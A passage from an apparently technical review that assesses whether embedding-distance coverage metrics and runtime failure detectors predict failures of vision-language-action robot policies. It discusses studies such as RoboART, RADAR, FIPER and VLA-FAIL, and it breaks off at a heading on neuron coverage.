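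Across the 14 encoders, the metric had a correlation of 0.87 with the policy's success in perturbed scenes, while accuracy at recognising objects in photographs had a correlation of only 0.17. In clean scenes, the metric's correlation was 0.49 and not statistically significant, perhaps because success there varied only between 78% and 87%. Every public encoder scored below π0.5, and using any of them as a target reduced success in perturbed scenes by 10 to 39 percentage points.

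The correlation of 0.87 depends heavily on the extremes. Among the 11 public encoders, it is 0.74, and without MAE and VC-1, the two that scored lowest, it is roughly zero. The metric can therefore identify a very poor encoder, but these results give no reason to prefer DINOv2 to SigLIP or VGGT because it scores higher. The fine-tuned π0 scored well above π0.5 but still made the policy worse.

The random network scored 0.495 in clean scenes. An untrained network responds mainly to overall similarity between pictures, which is apparently enough to reach that score when the background never changes, because two images of one task look most alike when the arm is in the same place. About 0.5 is therefore the baseline for clean scenes, and VGGT falls below it. The definition also allows a state's neighbours to come from the same demonstration, where both the picture and the action change little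 from one moment to the next. In a test on a real robot, Zhang and colleagues drew neighbours only from other demonstrations, and DINOv2 scored 0.292. The tasks were different too, so the restriction on neighbours may not explain the whole drop, but an assessor should adopt it.

The results support the idea that robot training improves a policy's features for measuring distance. Even before fine-tuning on these tasks, π0.5 scored higher than every public encoder. But the benefit depends on the policy. Averaged over clean and perturbed scenes, DINOv2 scored 0.509, compared with 0.544 for π0.5, 0.522 for π0, 0.459 for SmolVLA and 0.314 for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT scored lowest even though its image encoder includes a version of DINOv2. Using DINOv2 as a training target helped SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, which scored below it, and harmed π0 and π0.5, which scored above it.

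These results are only indirect evidence about coverage. The experiments show what happens when a policy learns to imitate an encoder, but an encoder that is a poor target for imitation could still be a useful outside check if it separates inputs that the policy merges. The study did not measure coverage or test whether it was lower where the policy failed.

A second study, *HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that action-based scores may not carry over between settings. It compared 20 frozen encoders by training the same kind of policy on each. It also trained a small network to estimate the commanded motion from an encoder's features at two moments 16 steps apart. Among the vision encoders, this network's error had a correlation of −0.75 with policy success on one set of simulated tasks and −0.47 on another. Choosing the five encoders with the lowest error gave a policy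 within half a point of the best on the first set, but did worse than choosing at random on the second.

Liang and colleagues also retrained the policy on pooled features, replacing each camera image's patch features with their average, and its success rate with DINOv2 fell from 32.3% to 9.9%. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that their metric predicted success slightly better with pooled features than with a patch-by-patch comparison. Pooled features can evidently be good enough to rank encoders while lacking much of the detail a policy needs to act.

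### Retrieval of demonstrations that require the same action

Gao and colleagues built a dataset in which they already knew which changes required a new motion. They used it to test RADAR, their system for retrieving and analysing demonstrations, on ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot. The dataset has 2,328 variations of three tasks: putting an object on a plate, unzipping a lunch bag and folding a dress. None of these variations were in the training data of the policies they compared.

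Some variations changed only the scene's appearance, such as the object's colour, the background or the brightness. Others changed the required motion, for instance by moving the object or altering its shape. Gao and colleagues call a test task in-distribution if some demonstration matches it in both appearance and motion. The task requires visual generalization if a demonstration matches only its motion, and behavioural generalization if none matches its motion.

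In the easier of two retrieval tests, the matching demonstration had slightly different brightness and wording. With embeddings from the policies (π0, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics On-Device) and from DINOv3, more than 95% of the matches ranked within the nearest 5% of the dataset. PaliGemma 2 and SigLIP 2 did much worse, which Gao and colleagues attribute to their sensitivity to the new wording.

In the harder test, the target demonstration looked different but required the same motion. Gemini Robotics On-Device did best on two of the three tasks, and only π0.5 came close. PaliGemma 2, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 all did much worse. Overall, the policy embeddings recovered 80% to 90% of the relevant examples within the nearest 5% to 10% of the data.

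In the plate task, changes to the required motion generally moved the policy embeddings farther than changes in appearance did, most clearly for Gemini Robotics On-Device. The two ranges of distances overlapped more for the other three encoders, so a coverage radius in their embedding spaces would either reject many harmless changes in appearance or accept many changes that require a different motion.

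The comparison is not entirely fair because Gao and colleagues gave DINOv3 only the overhead camera image, while the policies also received other camera views, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. Each scene in the plate task has an object on each side of the plate, and the instruction specifies which to pick up. DINOv3 therefore produced the same embedding for two tasks that require opposite motions. SigLIP 2 received only the overhead image and the instruction.

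PaliGemma 2 is a better comparison because it received much the same inputs as the policies but had no robot training. A version of Gemini Robotics On-Device trained on a quarter of the robot data, from the most common scenes, also did worse than the full version. These results are good evidence that robot training makes distances more sensitive to the required action. They don't show how much worse than the policies DINOv3 would have done with equal inputs.

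Even with a policy's own features, embedding distances can rank changes to a scene in the wrong order. In a small test with CogACT, another VLA policy, Gao and colleagues edited a picture of a knife beside a plate. Replacing the knife with a fork of the same handle shape changed the embedding by a cosine distance of 0.021, and replacing it with a spoon changed it by 0.064, while moving the knife changed it by 0.145. This order is correct because the fork and the spoon need the same grasp as the knife. In a second series of edits, moving the knife produced a distance of 0.130, but a combination of visual changes that ended with a granite counter produced 0.201. Any radius large enough to accept those visual changes would therefore also accept the moved knife.

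### Labelling the differences

In RADAR's second stage, a Gemini model uses an overhead image and the instruction to compare the test task with each of the 20 nearest demonstrations. It describes differences in categories such as object position, object shape and background, then labels each demonstration. If it labels at least one demonstration a full match, RADAR classifies the test as in-distribution.

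This changes the effect of encoder errors. If the dataset has no demonstration of the required motion, the system correctly reports a gap whichever 20 demonstrations the encoder finds, as long as their labels are correct. If a suitable demonstration exists but the encoder misses it, the system reports a gap that isn't there. An encoder's blind spot therefore causes a false alarm rather than hiding a gap as it would in an ordinary coverage figure. The 20 included at least one relevant demonstration in over 96% of cases, so these false alarms were uncommon.

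The labels become the main weakness. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with embeddings from Gemini Robotics On-Device. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

| Task | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the test required a new motion |
|---|---|---|
| Putting an object on a plate | 92.5% | 100% |
| Unzipping a lunch bag | 72.8% | 54.0% |
| Folding a dress | 55.2% | 33.3% |

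The model often missed subtle changes, such as a slightly rotated bag or a dress of a different size. Of the 197 tests that required a new motion, it labelled 37 as changes of appearance and 18 as fully in-distribution. These errors are the dangerous ones because they suggest that the robot already has a suitable demonstration. Gao and colleagues found that requiring two matching demonstrations instead of one raised accuracy to 71.0% on dresses but reduced it to 84.7% on the plate task.

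Stronger models may improve on this, though Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on dresses. On 35 tasks from an earlier benchmark, agreement with human labels rose from 60.0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system also found at least one kind of error in human labels, where benchmark designers had classed some scenes as in-distribution although people were visible in the background.

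Two limits would remain even with a better model. The comparison uses only the first image of each task, so it can miss differences that appear during the movement, such as when a part has to fit tightly into a hole. All the labelling models also came from the Gemini family, and the policy that selected the examples appears to as well, judging by its name and developer, so the two stages could have the same weaknesses. A labeller from another developer, or a person checking a sample of the pairs, would give a more independent result.

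### Changes to an encoder during policy fine-tuning

A policy's features change as it learns to act, so distances measured with the public version of its encoder can become misleading. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. They tested both models on boards printed with colours, arrows, road signs and other symbols. Both scored 69% on colours, but OpenVLA scored lower than Prismatic on arrows (26% against 47%) and public information signs (24% against 62%).

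The two models performed slightly different tasks. Prismatic answered questions about still images, while OpenVLA had to place a carrot on the correct board. Kachaev and colleagues kept the movement easy, and the equal scores on colour suggest that movement wasn't the main obstacle. But some of the loss may come from difficulty connecting the symbol to an action.

A second test avoids this problem by reading the features directly. A linear classifier trained on OpenVLA's internal features recognised objects in 100 categories with 79.9% accuracy. After the researchers fine-tuned the policy on 1,400 demonstrations, accuracy fell to 77.5%. The average loss is small, but it could include a large loss for one detail that matters.

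Freezing the encoder would keep it identical to the public version, but in this experiment it reduced the policy's success rates to between 1% and 5%, from between 23% and 81% with ordinary fine-tuning. The policies in Liang and colleagues' main comparison did work with frozen encoders, though fine-tuning the encoder improved success in all ten cases they tested.

In those cases, after each of the five encoders was fine-tuned on one set of tasks, a small network could better predict the robot's commanded motion and joint positions from that encoder's features. For four of the five encoders, however, the network became worse at locating objects. Fine-tuning can therefore improve action prediction on the training tasks while losing information that a coverage metric would need to detect an object in a new place.

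Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FiberTune*, offer an explanation. Let $\bar r$ be the average of the policy's visual features, $f$ the part of the network that turns them into an action, and $J$ the matrix that describes how the action responds to small changes in them. Then

$$f(\bar r+\Delta\bar r)\approx f(\bar r)+J\,\Delta\bar r.$$

If $J\,\Delta\bar r=0$, the change has almost no effect on the action or, therefore, on the training loss, so training does not directly encourage the policy to preserve such differences. For example, a block's colour may have little effect on the action while the arm is approaching, even if it later determines where the block should go.

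Lin and colleagues fine-tuned policies with standard methods, removed the feature directions that best predicted the action, and compared the remaining features with those of a frozen outside encoder. Similarity ranged from 0.11 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. In π0.5, the remaining features varied along the equivalent of only four to eight directions. They did not report the same measurements before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two sets of features fine-tuning caused.

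Fine-tuning also changes a policy's features gradually and unevenly. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) found that fine-tuning π0 on actions alone progressively eroded the structure it had inherited. Kachaev and colleagues' remedy worked best in OpenVLA's middle and later layers, where image and language information combine, so they infer that most of the damage occurs there. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ in the last third of the language model but are nearly the same in the earlier layers. The public encoder may therefore still approximate the policy's image encoder fairly well but be a poor guide to the features that determine the action.

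Fine-tuning can raise the behavioural structure metric at the same time. Zhang and colleagues report that SmolVLA's score on held-out demonstrations rose from 0.46 to 0.56 in the first 5,000 steps. Its features had become better at grouping states by the actions in the demonstrated tasks. The score does not measure differences between states that never affected those actions.

### Where expert actions run out

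The original cup-and-plate dataset contained only demonstrations with the cup on the left. The behavioural structure metric would compare those demonstrations only with each other, so an encoder that did not encode the cup's side could score as well as one that did. To reveal this flaw, someone would have to demonstrate the task with the cup on the right, but the coverage metric had failed to identify that condition as missing. Zhang and colleagues could score encoders in perturbed scenes because they also had expert demonstrations from those scenes.

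Where demonstrations exist, neighbouring states can have different expert actions for reasons unrelated to the encoder. Two experts may choose different correct actions, which the metric counts as disagreement. The image may also lack the information needed to choose an action. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built 12 simulated tasks in which nearly identical views call for different next moves, such as putting a piece of bread in a pan or returning it to a plate. About half of each state's five nearest neighbours required a different move (49.7% with Qwen3-VL's embeddings and 51.3% with PaliGemma 2's). The correct move depended on what the robot had just done, which no encoder could recover from the current image alone. Before attributing disagreement to an encoder, an assessor should check whether a person could choose the right action from the same inputs.

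A simulator can supply outcomes without an expert. Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, tried 300 action sequences in each of 21 simulated object-placement tasks. They tested whether the embedding distance between the resulting image and a picture of the goal reflected the object's true distance from its goal. For six DINO and V-JEPA encoders (V-JEPA learns from video), the rank correlation was at most 0.11 when they compared whole images. The correlation was 0.87 when they used only the centre of the object's outline.

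A separate analysis with DINOv3 traced the problem to the object's small size in the image. The background accounted for 64% of the difference between features, the robot for 33% and the object for less than 3%. These comparisons were between outcomes in a single scene, which differ less than most scenes in a coverage calculation do, but differences of this kind decide whether a grasp or a placement succeeds. The same method could test arrangements that no expert has demonstrated, if someone has thought to model them.

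## Robot trials of embedding distance as a predictor of failure

The best evidence for own-encoder metrics comes from trials on real robots. In more than 500 trials at Google DeepMind, distances in a policy's own embedding space predicted fairly well how much a change in lighting, background or table height would lower its success rate. The same kind of distance can warn of a failure while a robot is working, although many of the warnings are false alarms and some failures trigger no warning.

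These trials bear on two claims, that a large distance from the training data often predicts failure and that a small distance shows the policy is safe. An assessor who accepts a high coverage figure assumes the second claim. The error bound proves neither, because a large distance only loosens the bound and a small distance does not limit the difference in correct actions.

### How RoboART predicts a success rate

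In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict how changes in a robot's surroundings would affect a policy without physically making those changes. Their system, RoboART, needs the policy, some images from normal ("nominal") conditions, and the policy's success rate in those conditions.

Majumdar and colleagues started with photographs from the first moment of held-out episodes. Google's image generator Imagen 3 made four edited versions of each photograph, following a written instruction such as adding a trash can at the edge of the table. The vision-language model Gemini Pro 1.5 then picked the best version or rejected all four. The researchers collected 100 edited images for each change.

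They then pass each edited image through the policy and record the features that its action generator receives. These combine the camera images with the robot's joint positions and the object that the operator has selected, so the measurement comes close to covering everything the action generator uses, as the first term of the error bound requires. The anomaly score of an input $x$ is its average cosine distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours $N_k(x)$ among the nominal training images:

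$$s(x)=\frac1k\sum_{d\in N_k(x)}\big(1-\cos(\varphi(x),\varphi(d))\big).$$

An image counts as an anomaly if its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. For a set $S_f$ of images edited to show the change $f$, the predicted success rate is one minus the share of anomalies:

$$\hat R_f=1-\frac{|\{x\in S_f:\,s(x)>\tau\}|}{|S_f|}.$$

With $k=1$, this is the formula for embedding coverage, where the edited images are the expected inputs and $\tau$ is the radius. RoboART therefore directly tests whether coverage can be used in place of a success rate.

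The threshold $\tau$ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets limits by ranking the scores of held-out examples. With $n$ validation images and a nominal success rate $R$, $\tau$ is the $\lceil (n+1)R\rceil$-th smallest score. For 100 images and a success rate of 65%, $101\times0.65=65.65$, so $\tau$ is the 66th smallest score. Barring ties, a new nominal image has a 35 in 101 chance of scoring above $\tau$, or 34.7%, just under the nominal failure rate of 35%. If 80 of the 100 images edited to show blue light scored above $\tau$, RoboART would predict a success rate of 20% under blue light.

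This calibration matches only a rate, so the robot need not fail in the 34 validation scenes above the threshold, and it may fail in some of the others. The threshold is also much stricter than a developer would normally choose for a coverage report, since about a third of ordinary held-out images count as uncovered.

### Results on the robot

Majumdar and colleagues tested two diffusion policies that grasp objects with one arm. One was a plain diffusion policy, and the other was a hybrid that switched to a conventional motion planner when the arm was far from any object. Both learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations under fixed lighting on a pink mat, and both succeeded in about 65% of 30 nominal trials.

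They ran each policy at least 20 times under each of twelve changes: red, green or blue lighting; a red, green or blue background; a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop or a candle in view; a person close to the table; and a different table height. Although the training data included many object positions, changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference. These effects were hard to guess, but RoboART correctly predicted which of the two changes would be worse.

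| Measure | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in predicted success rate, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average error in predicted success rate, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The measured success rates are uncertain. With 20 trials and a true success rate $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/20}$, which is 11 percentage points at 50% and 7 points at 10%. Even predictions that matched the true rates exactly would have an average error of up to about 0.09, so the hybrid policy's 0.10 is close to the best result this experiment could show. Majumdar and colleagues describe errors up to 0.19 as roughly within the range of noise, but that is too generous, since 0.19 is about twice the average error expected from sampling alone.

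The rank correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only twelve changes. Their approximate 95% intervals are 0.4 to 0.95 for the hybrid policy and 0.2 to 0.9 for the plain one. The hybrid policy's correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 across the values of $k$ and numbers of reference images that Majumdar and colleagues tried, and the results in the table come from settings near the top of that range.

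In the rows for real images, Majumdar and colleagues computed the distances from photographs taken at the start of the robot trials, so the image editor wasn't involved. The hybrid policy's average error doubled to 0.20, although removing the editor might seem likely to improve the predictions. They point out that they had only about 20 real images per change, compared with 100 edited ones. Noise in 20 images and 20 trials together would explain an average error of up to about 0.13, so it probably doesn't account for all of the 0.20.

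For the plain policy, the standard threshold counted most of the real images as anomalies. The researchers recalculated it as if the nominal success rate were 80%. With 70 validation images, this moved the threshold from the 47th smallest score to the 57th. The correction was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the original threshold fail, and a developer with no robot trials would not have known to make it.

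Still, this is a success for own-encoder metrics, which gave a useful ranking of twelve changes for each of two policies with different architectures, mostly without anyone having to alter the physical scene. Majumdar and colleagues then collected about 100 more demonstrations under each of the three changes with the worst predictions for the hybrid policy (blue lighting, blue background and table height). After further training, the policy's success rate under those changes rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under lighting and background colours for which they had collected no new demonstrations. They didn't collect comparable data under changes with milder predictions, so the gain shows that more varied data helped, but not how much RoboART's choice of changes contributed.

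### Limits of the predictions

RoboART can only predict the effect of changes that a camera can see. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that becomes heavier without looking different, which RoboART would miss. They also acknowledge that an anomaly is not the same as a failure, and that measuring only the first image of an episode leaves out whatever happens later.

The other learned models also introduce errors. Imagen 3 changed the colour of the light but left the shadows unchanged, and it edited each camera's image separately, so a new object could have one shape in the overhead view and another in the wrist view. To simulate a different table height, Majumdar and colleagues enlarged the part of the image containing the table, but the prompt they list for that edit also recolours the mat, so the colour change may have contributed to the large distance. Gemini Pro 1.5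 checks whether an edit matches its instruction, but any unrequested change it fails to detect affects the prediction. Running the editor with an instruction to change nothing would show how much distance the editing alone adds.

The trials also don't show that the policy's own features were necessary. Majumdar and colleagues didn't repeat the predictions with CLIP or DINOv2, which might have ranked changes as visible as blue light or a new background just as well. Most of the twelve changes altered the scene's appearance but barely affected the correct grasp, with table height the main exception. None of the twelve resembled the cup-and-plate example. If the policy's features were the same for two scenes like those, RoboART would predict nominal performance for both.

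### Embedding similarity as a guide to data collection

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, put embedding distance to a more forgiving use. They wanted to know which conditions a developer should vary when collecting the next batch of demonstrations. Their method groups the conditions into pairs, such as lighting with table texture. For each pair, it trains policies on increasing numbers of the existing demonstrations and fits a curve to their success rates,

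$$\hat\Phi(n)=1-a(n+m)^b,\qquad a>0,\ b<0,$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations that vary the pair and $m$ is the number of all other demonstrations. The developer extends each curve and spends the budget on the pair with the largest predicted gain.

Measuring success for every policy takes many robot trials, so Zha and colleagues also tried a substitute. For each image $x$ in a sample $E$ from the target conditions, they found the most similar training image according to the policy $\pi$ and averaged the results:

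$$\bar c_\pi=\frac1{|E|}\sum_{x\in E}\max_{d\in D}\cos\big(\varphi_\pi(x),\varphi_\pi(d)\big).$$

They rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. The sample needs only the first image of each scene, so collecting it requires setting up the target conditions and photographing them, but not running the robot.

The table shows the success rates of simulated policies after the extra demonstrations. An equal split gives every condition the same number of extra demonstrations, and the "weakest condition" strategy gives all of them to the condition where the current policy does worst.

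| Task | Extra demonstrations | Equal split | Weakest condition | Guided by embedding similarity | Guided by measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 20 | 56.1% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 62.0% |
| Peg insertion | 20 | 43.8% | 42.0% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Pulling a cube with a tool | 20 | 57.7% | 73.3% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Pick and place | 100 | 64.3% | 65.9% | 74.1% | 64.4% |
| Peg insertion | 100 | 49.5% | 52.7% | 53.3% | 57.9% |
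| Pulling a cube with a tool | 100 | 78.5% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 83.4% |

Embedding similarity beat the equal split in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, pulling a cube with 100 extra demonstrations, it did about five points worse, although Zha and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed the alternatives. On average, it beat the equal split by 10.7 points with 20 extra demonstrations and by 2.8 points with 100.

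The method was also less stable than it appears from these averages. When Zha and colleagues averaged over the five most similar training images instead of using only the closest, success at pulling the cube with 20 extra demonstrations fell from 73.5% to 41.7%. With 100 extra demonstrations, the same change raised it from 73.4% to 86.6%. In the pick-and-place task, similarity did better than the measured success it was meant to replace, but chance may have had a lot to do with that because all the conditions mattered about equally.

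They also fine-tuned π0 on three real tasks, training only its action module. Here the "embedding" was the pattern of attention, or how strongly the action module draws on each part of the input. Similarity identified the most useful pair of conditions in two of the three tasks. These pairs were camera position and distracting objects for one version of folding a towel, and table texture and lighting for putting a computer mouse in a drawer. Similarity ranked the pairs wrongly in the other towel task. A different internal feature, the partly formed action after the first denoising step, could identify the least useful pair in the same two tasks but not the most useful one. Even within one policy, the answer depends on which features the developer measures.

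These results make embedding similarity a sensible tool for planning data collection when robot time is scarce. If a developer uses it and chooses the wrong pair, some demonstrations are wasted. But each comparison involves policies with different features, so a policy that placed all images close together could have a high similarity without having learned to handle them.

### Detectors for running policies

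RoboART predicts an average over many scenes. A runtime detector has the harder job of predicting, during a single run, whether that run will fail. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared several such detectors on single-task policies for sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped block, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They provoked failures by changing conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope.

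None of the detectors learned from failures. The researchers calibrated each one on 50 successful runs for the simulated tasks and 10 for the real ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | What it measures | Average balanced accuracy | Range over five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
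| PCA-kmeans | Distance from image features to the nearest cluster of familiar ones | 0.61 | 0.50–0.75 |
| RND-OE | Error of a network trained to predict a fixed random function of familiar image features | 0.67 | 0.55–0.80 |
| logpZO | How improbable the image features are under a learned distribution | 0.69 | 0.55–0.92 |
| STAC | Disagreement between successive action plans | 0.68 | 0.48–0.88 |
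| ACE | Spread of the actions the policy might take | 0.74 | 0.65–0.82 |
| FIPER | RND-OE and ACE together | 0.78 | 0.66–0.96 |

PCA-kmeans is the detector most like an embedding coverage metric, and it did worst. Its main weakness was false alarms, which only 24% of successful runs avoided, because the policies could handle many of the unfamiliar scenes. The other two detectors based on image features did somewhat better. On the T-shaped block, however, all three scored close to chance, while both action-based detectors reached 0.71.

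FIPER raises an alarm only when the images look unfamiliar and the actions are also uncertain. This reduces false alarms, and FIPER still predicted 91% of the failures. But if the encoder maps a new scene close to familiar ones, FIPER raises no alarm, however uncertain the actions are. Römer and colleagues also tried an alarm that needed only one of the two signals. With its best threshold, it predicted 93% of failures, but the share of successful runs that triggered an alarm rose from 35% to 57%.

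Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, chose the version in which either signal is enough, and tested it on two VLA policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA. Their distance signal takes the features $f$ just before the policy's last layer and compares them with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the fine-tuning data:

$$(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu).$$

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary widely. They calculate it separately for each future action in the plan and take the largest value. Their second signal measures how far each new action plan differs from the part of the previous plan that it replaces.

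A Mahalanobis distance can miss a gap in the demonstrations that a nearest-neighbour distance would detect. If the demonstrations have the cup only at the far left or the far right, and the features encode its position along a line, the mean lies in the middle, where there are no demonstrations. A cup in the middle then gets the smallest Mahalanobis distance.

Seligmann and colleagues scored the signals by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. Averaged over six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each, distance scored 0.91 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5, while the consistency of the action plans scored 0.95 and 0.83. On LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to the LIBERO tasks, distance scored 0.87 and 0.64, and plan consistency scored 0.96 and 0.75. Distance detected failures sooner, often before the robot's motion became erratic. It was also better at recognising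 when a robot kept retrying the same movement or fell back on a habitual motion that didn't suit the scene.

A good score of this kind doesn't guarantee a good threshold. In a task with blocks, distance scored 0.83 for X-VLA, but its threshold caught only 7% of the failures, compared with 47% for action consistency. The threshold was calibrated on only 20 runs, with 5% false alarms allowed. The rule from the RoboART example gives $\lceil21\times0.95\rceil=20$, which puts the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so a single unusual run can set it. Seligmann and colleagues attribute the low figures to outliers of this kind.

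### Distance compared with learned probes

If developers have recordings of failures, they can train a probe to recognise the features that precede them. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared such a probe with distances computed from the same features of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. A Gemini model judged from video when each mistake became apparent, and they counted a failure as detected only if the alarm had come by then.

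Each score below is the area under the curve of early detections against false alarms, for false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random would score at most 20%. The distance is a Mahalanobis distance. "New" tasks were not used to train or calibrate the detectors.

| Setting | Distance, familiar tasks | Distance, new tasks | Probe, familiar tasks | Probe, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
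| Ten LIBERO tasks, π0.5 | 85.7% | 40.2% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| Ten LIBERO tasks, GR00T N1.7 | 70.7% | 29.2% | 70.5% | 47.4% |
| LIBERO-X, individual tasks withheld | 69.6% | 30.6% | 67.9% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-X, a whole skill withheld | 71.2% | 15.9% | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 43.0% | 19.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% |

On familiar tasks, distance did as well as the probe or better in four of the five settings. On new tasks, its performance dropped much more than the probe's, and when the new task needed a skill absent from the training data, it was no better than guessing. STAC, which measures disagreement between action plans, scored between 21% and 34% on the familiar simulated tasks, far below distance. Seligmann and colleagues, however, found that action consistency usually did better than distance, so which kind of signal does better depends on the policy, the tasks and the exact method.

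Podolinsky and colleagues' distance also differs from a coverage metric in that it uses recorded failures. It measures how much closer a moment is to those failures than to recorded successes. The experiment shows that distances among familiar tasks transfer poorly, but not how well distance from the training data alone would have predicted failure.

The thresholds transferred poorly too. On new tasks, a standard conformal rule applied to the probe kept false alarms within the intended limit in at most 21% of runs of the experiment. Conformal guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. RoboART's guarantee likewise applies only to nominal images, and its predictions under blue light or at a new table height rely only on the observed correlation.

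A probe's high score can also be misleading. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered its success rate from 57% to 17%. A linear probe on its internal features separated the moments just before a failure from earlier ones with a score of 0.972, where 0.5 is chance. A measure of how much the actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496. But the probe had learned from runs of the same tasks with the same starting positions. Its score fell to 0.689 when the disturbance was a shaking camera instead, and even in undisturbed runs it gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. OpenVLA's features clearly contained information related to the coming failure, but we can't tell from this experiment how well a probe would predict failures in new episodes.

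### Failures without a warning

A robot policy often succeeds on unfamiliar inputs. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times with changes to the camera, lighting, background, instruction, image noise, object layout or the robot's starting position. OpenVLA still succeeded in 751 of those runs (54%). A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, if used to predict failure, would therefore have raised more false alarms than correct ones.

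The detector's misses are more relevant to coverage. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on OpenVLA's pooled image and language features to distinguish changed scenes from ordinary ones. On tasks held out from training, it recognised every camera change but only 61% of object layout changes, the lowest rate among the seven kinds of change. Layout changes are also the most likely to require a different motion. The classifier learned from labelled examples of these changes, which a coverage metric lacks, so a plain distance on the same features might well do worse. However, some of the missed changes were probably harmless, and pooling the features differently might reveal more of the layout changes.

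Seligmann and colleagues say their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops before finishing, or one that ignores its instruction, because in both cases the features and actions look normal. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found a similar weakness in another monitor. To detect stalled robots, they trained a linear probe to estimate from π0.5's pooled features how much of a task remained. The estimates were accurate, accounting for 95% of the variation, but they hardly changed when the researchers replaced the object named in the instruction, such as a pear with an apple. A robot that smoothly put the wrong fruit on the plate could therefore appear to be making good progress. A probe trained on swapped instructions did respond to the change, but it explained only 33% of the variation in ordinary runs.

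An irrelevant object could cause another kind of silent failure if it disrupts the policy only when it stands in certain places. An average over all positions, whether measured or predicted, would hide this failure. Suppose a candle makes a policy fail at 5 of 100 possible positions, and the policy succeeds 65% of the time at the other 95. Its average success rate would be 61.75%, only about 3 points below normal, which is too small a drop to detect in 20 trials with a standard error of 11 points. If a tester chose each of the 20 positions independently at random, the chance of never trying a bad one would be 36%.

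An embedding metric may not even place the five bad positions farther from the data than the other 95, because small objects contributed very little to the distance in the DINOv3 analysis of simulated placement tasks. A policy that fails at those positions must react to the candle somehow, but a small change in its features could be enough if the action generator is very sensitive there. Majumdar and colleagues included a candle among their twelve changes but reported only one success rate for it. Neither they nor the detector studies compared distance with failure position by position. RoboART could be adapted to make this comparison by editing the same candle into a grid of positions and then running the robot at the positions with the smallest distances as well as the largest.

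### What a small distance shows

The detector results give a rough estimate of how much less likely failure is when the embedding distance is small. PCA-kmeans had a balanced accuracy of 0.61 and raised no alarm in 24% of successful runs, so it must have caught about 98% of failures. In 1,000 runs with 100 failures, it would raise 782 alarms, 98 of them correct. An alarm would therefore raise the estimated chance of failure only from 10% to 12.5%. The other 218 runs would include just two failures, so the estimated chance of failure without an alarm would be about 1%.

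The absence of a warning meant almost nothing in Seligmann and colleagues' task with blocks. About 70% of X-VLA's runs failed, and the distance signal detected 7% of those failures with no false alarms. Of the runs without a warning, 68% failed. The difference between these two cases comes largely from the threshold. A developer can make the absence of a warning more reassuring by accepting more alarms, but a coverage metric with a radius that strict would report most ordinary scenes as uncovered.

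Both calculations also depend on which failures occurred. Römer and colleagues provoked failures with new block sizes, target positions and rope arrangements, and PCA-kmeans was sensitive to nearly all of them. This is little evidence about how it would handle a failure that begins with two scenes its features can't distinguish. RoboART's predictions that distracting objects would have mild effects have the same limitation. They were mostly right for the hybrid policy, which is some evidence that a small distance can accompany good performance, but only for a few objects the researchers had chosen in advance.

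These trials mainly test whether a large embedding distance predicts failure. It often does, well enough to rank visible changes and to decide where to look for failures first. The trials leave largely untested whether a small distance indicates safety, because the researchers started from known changes or from runs that happened to fail. A direct test would sample trials from the regions that count as covered under the metric and record how often the robot fails there.

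## Precedents in neural-network testing and aviation guidance

The robot trials left largely open whether a high coverage figure means that a policy is safe. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers asked a similar question about neuron coverage, an older measure of how well a network has been tested, based on the network's own internal activity, and got mostly discouraging answers. The aviation regulator EASA instead asks for data that cover the operating conditions themselves. Engineers can check this when a few numbers describe the conditions, but checking is much harder for a robot that works from camera images and written instructions.

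### Neuron coverage

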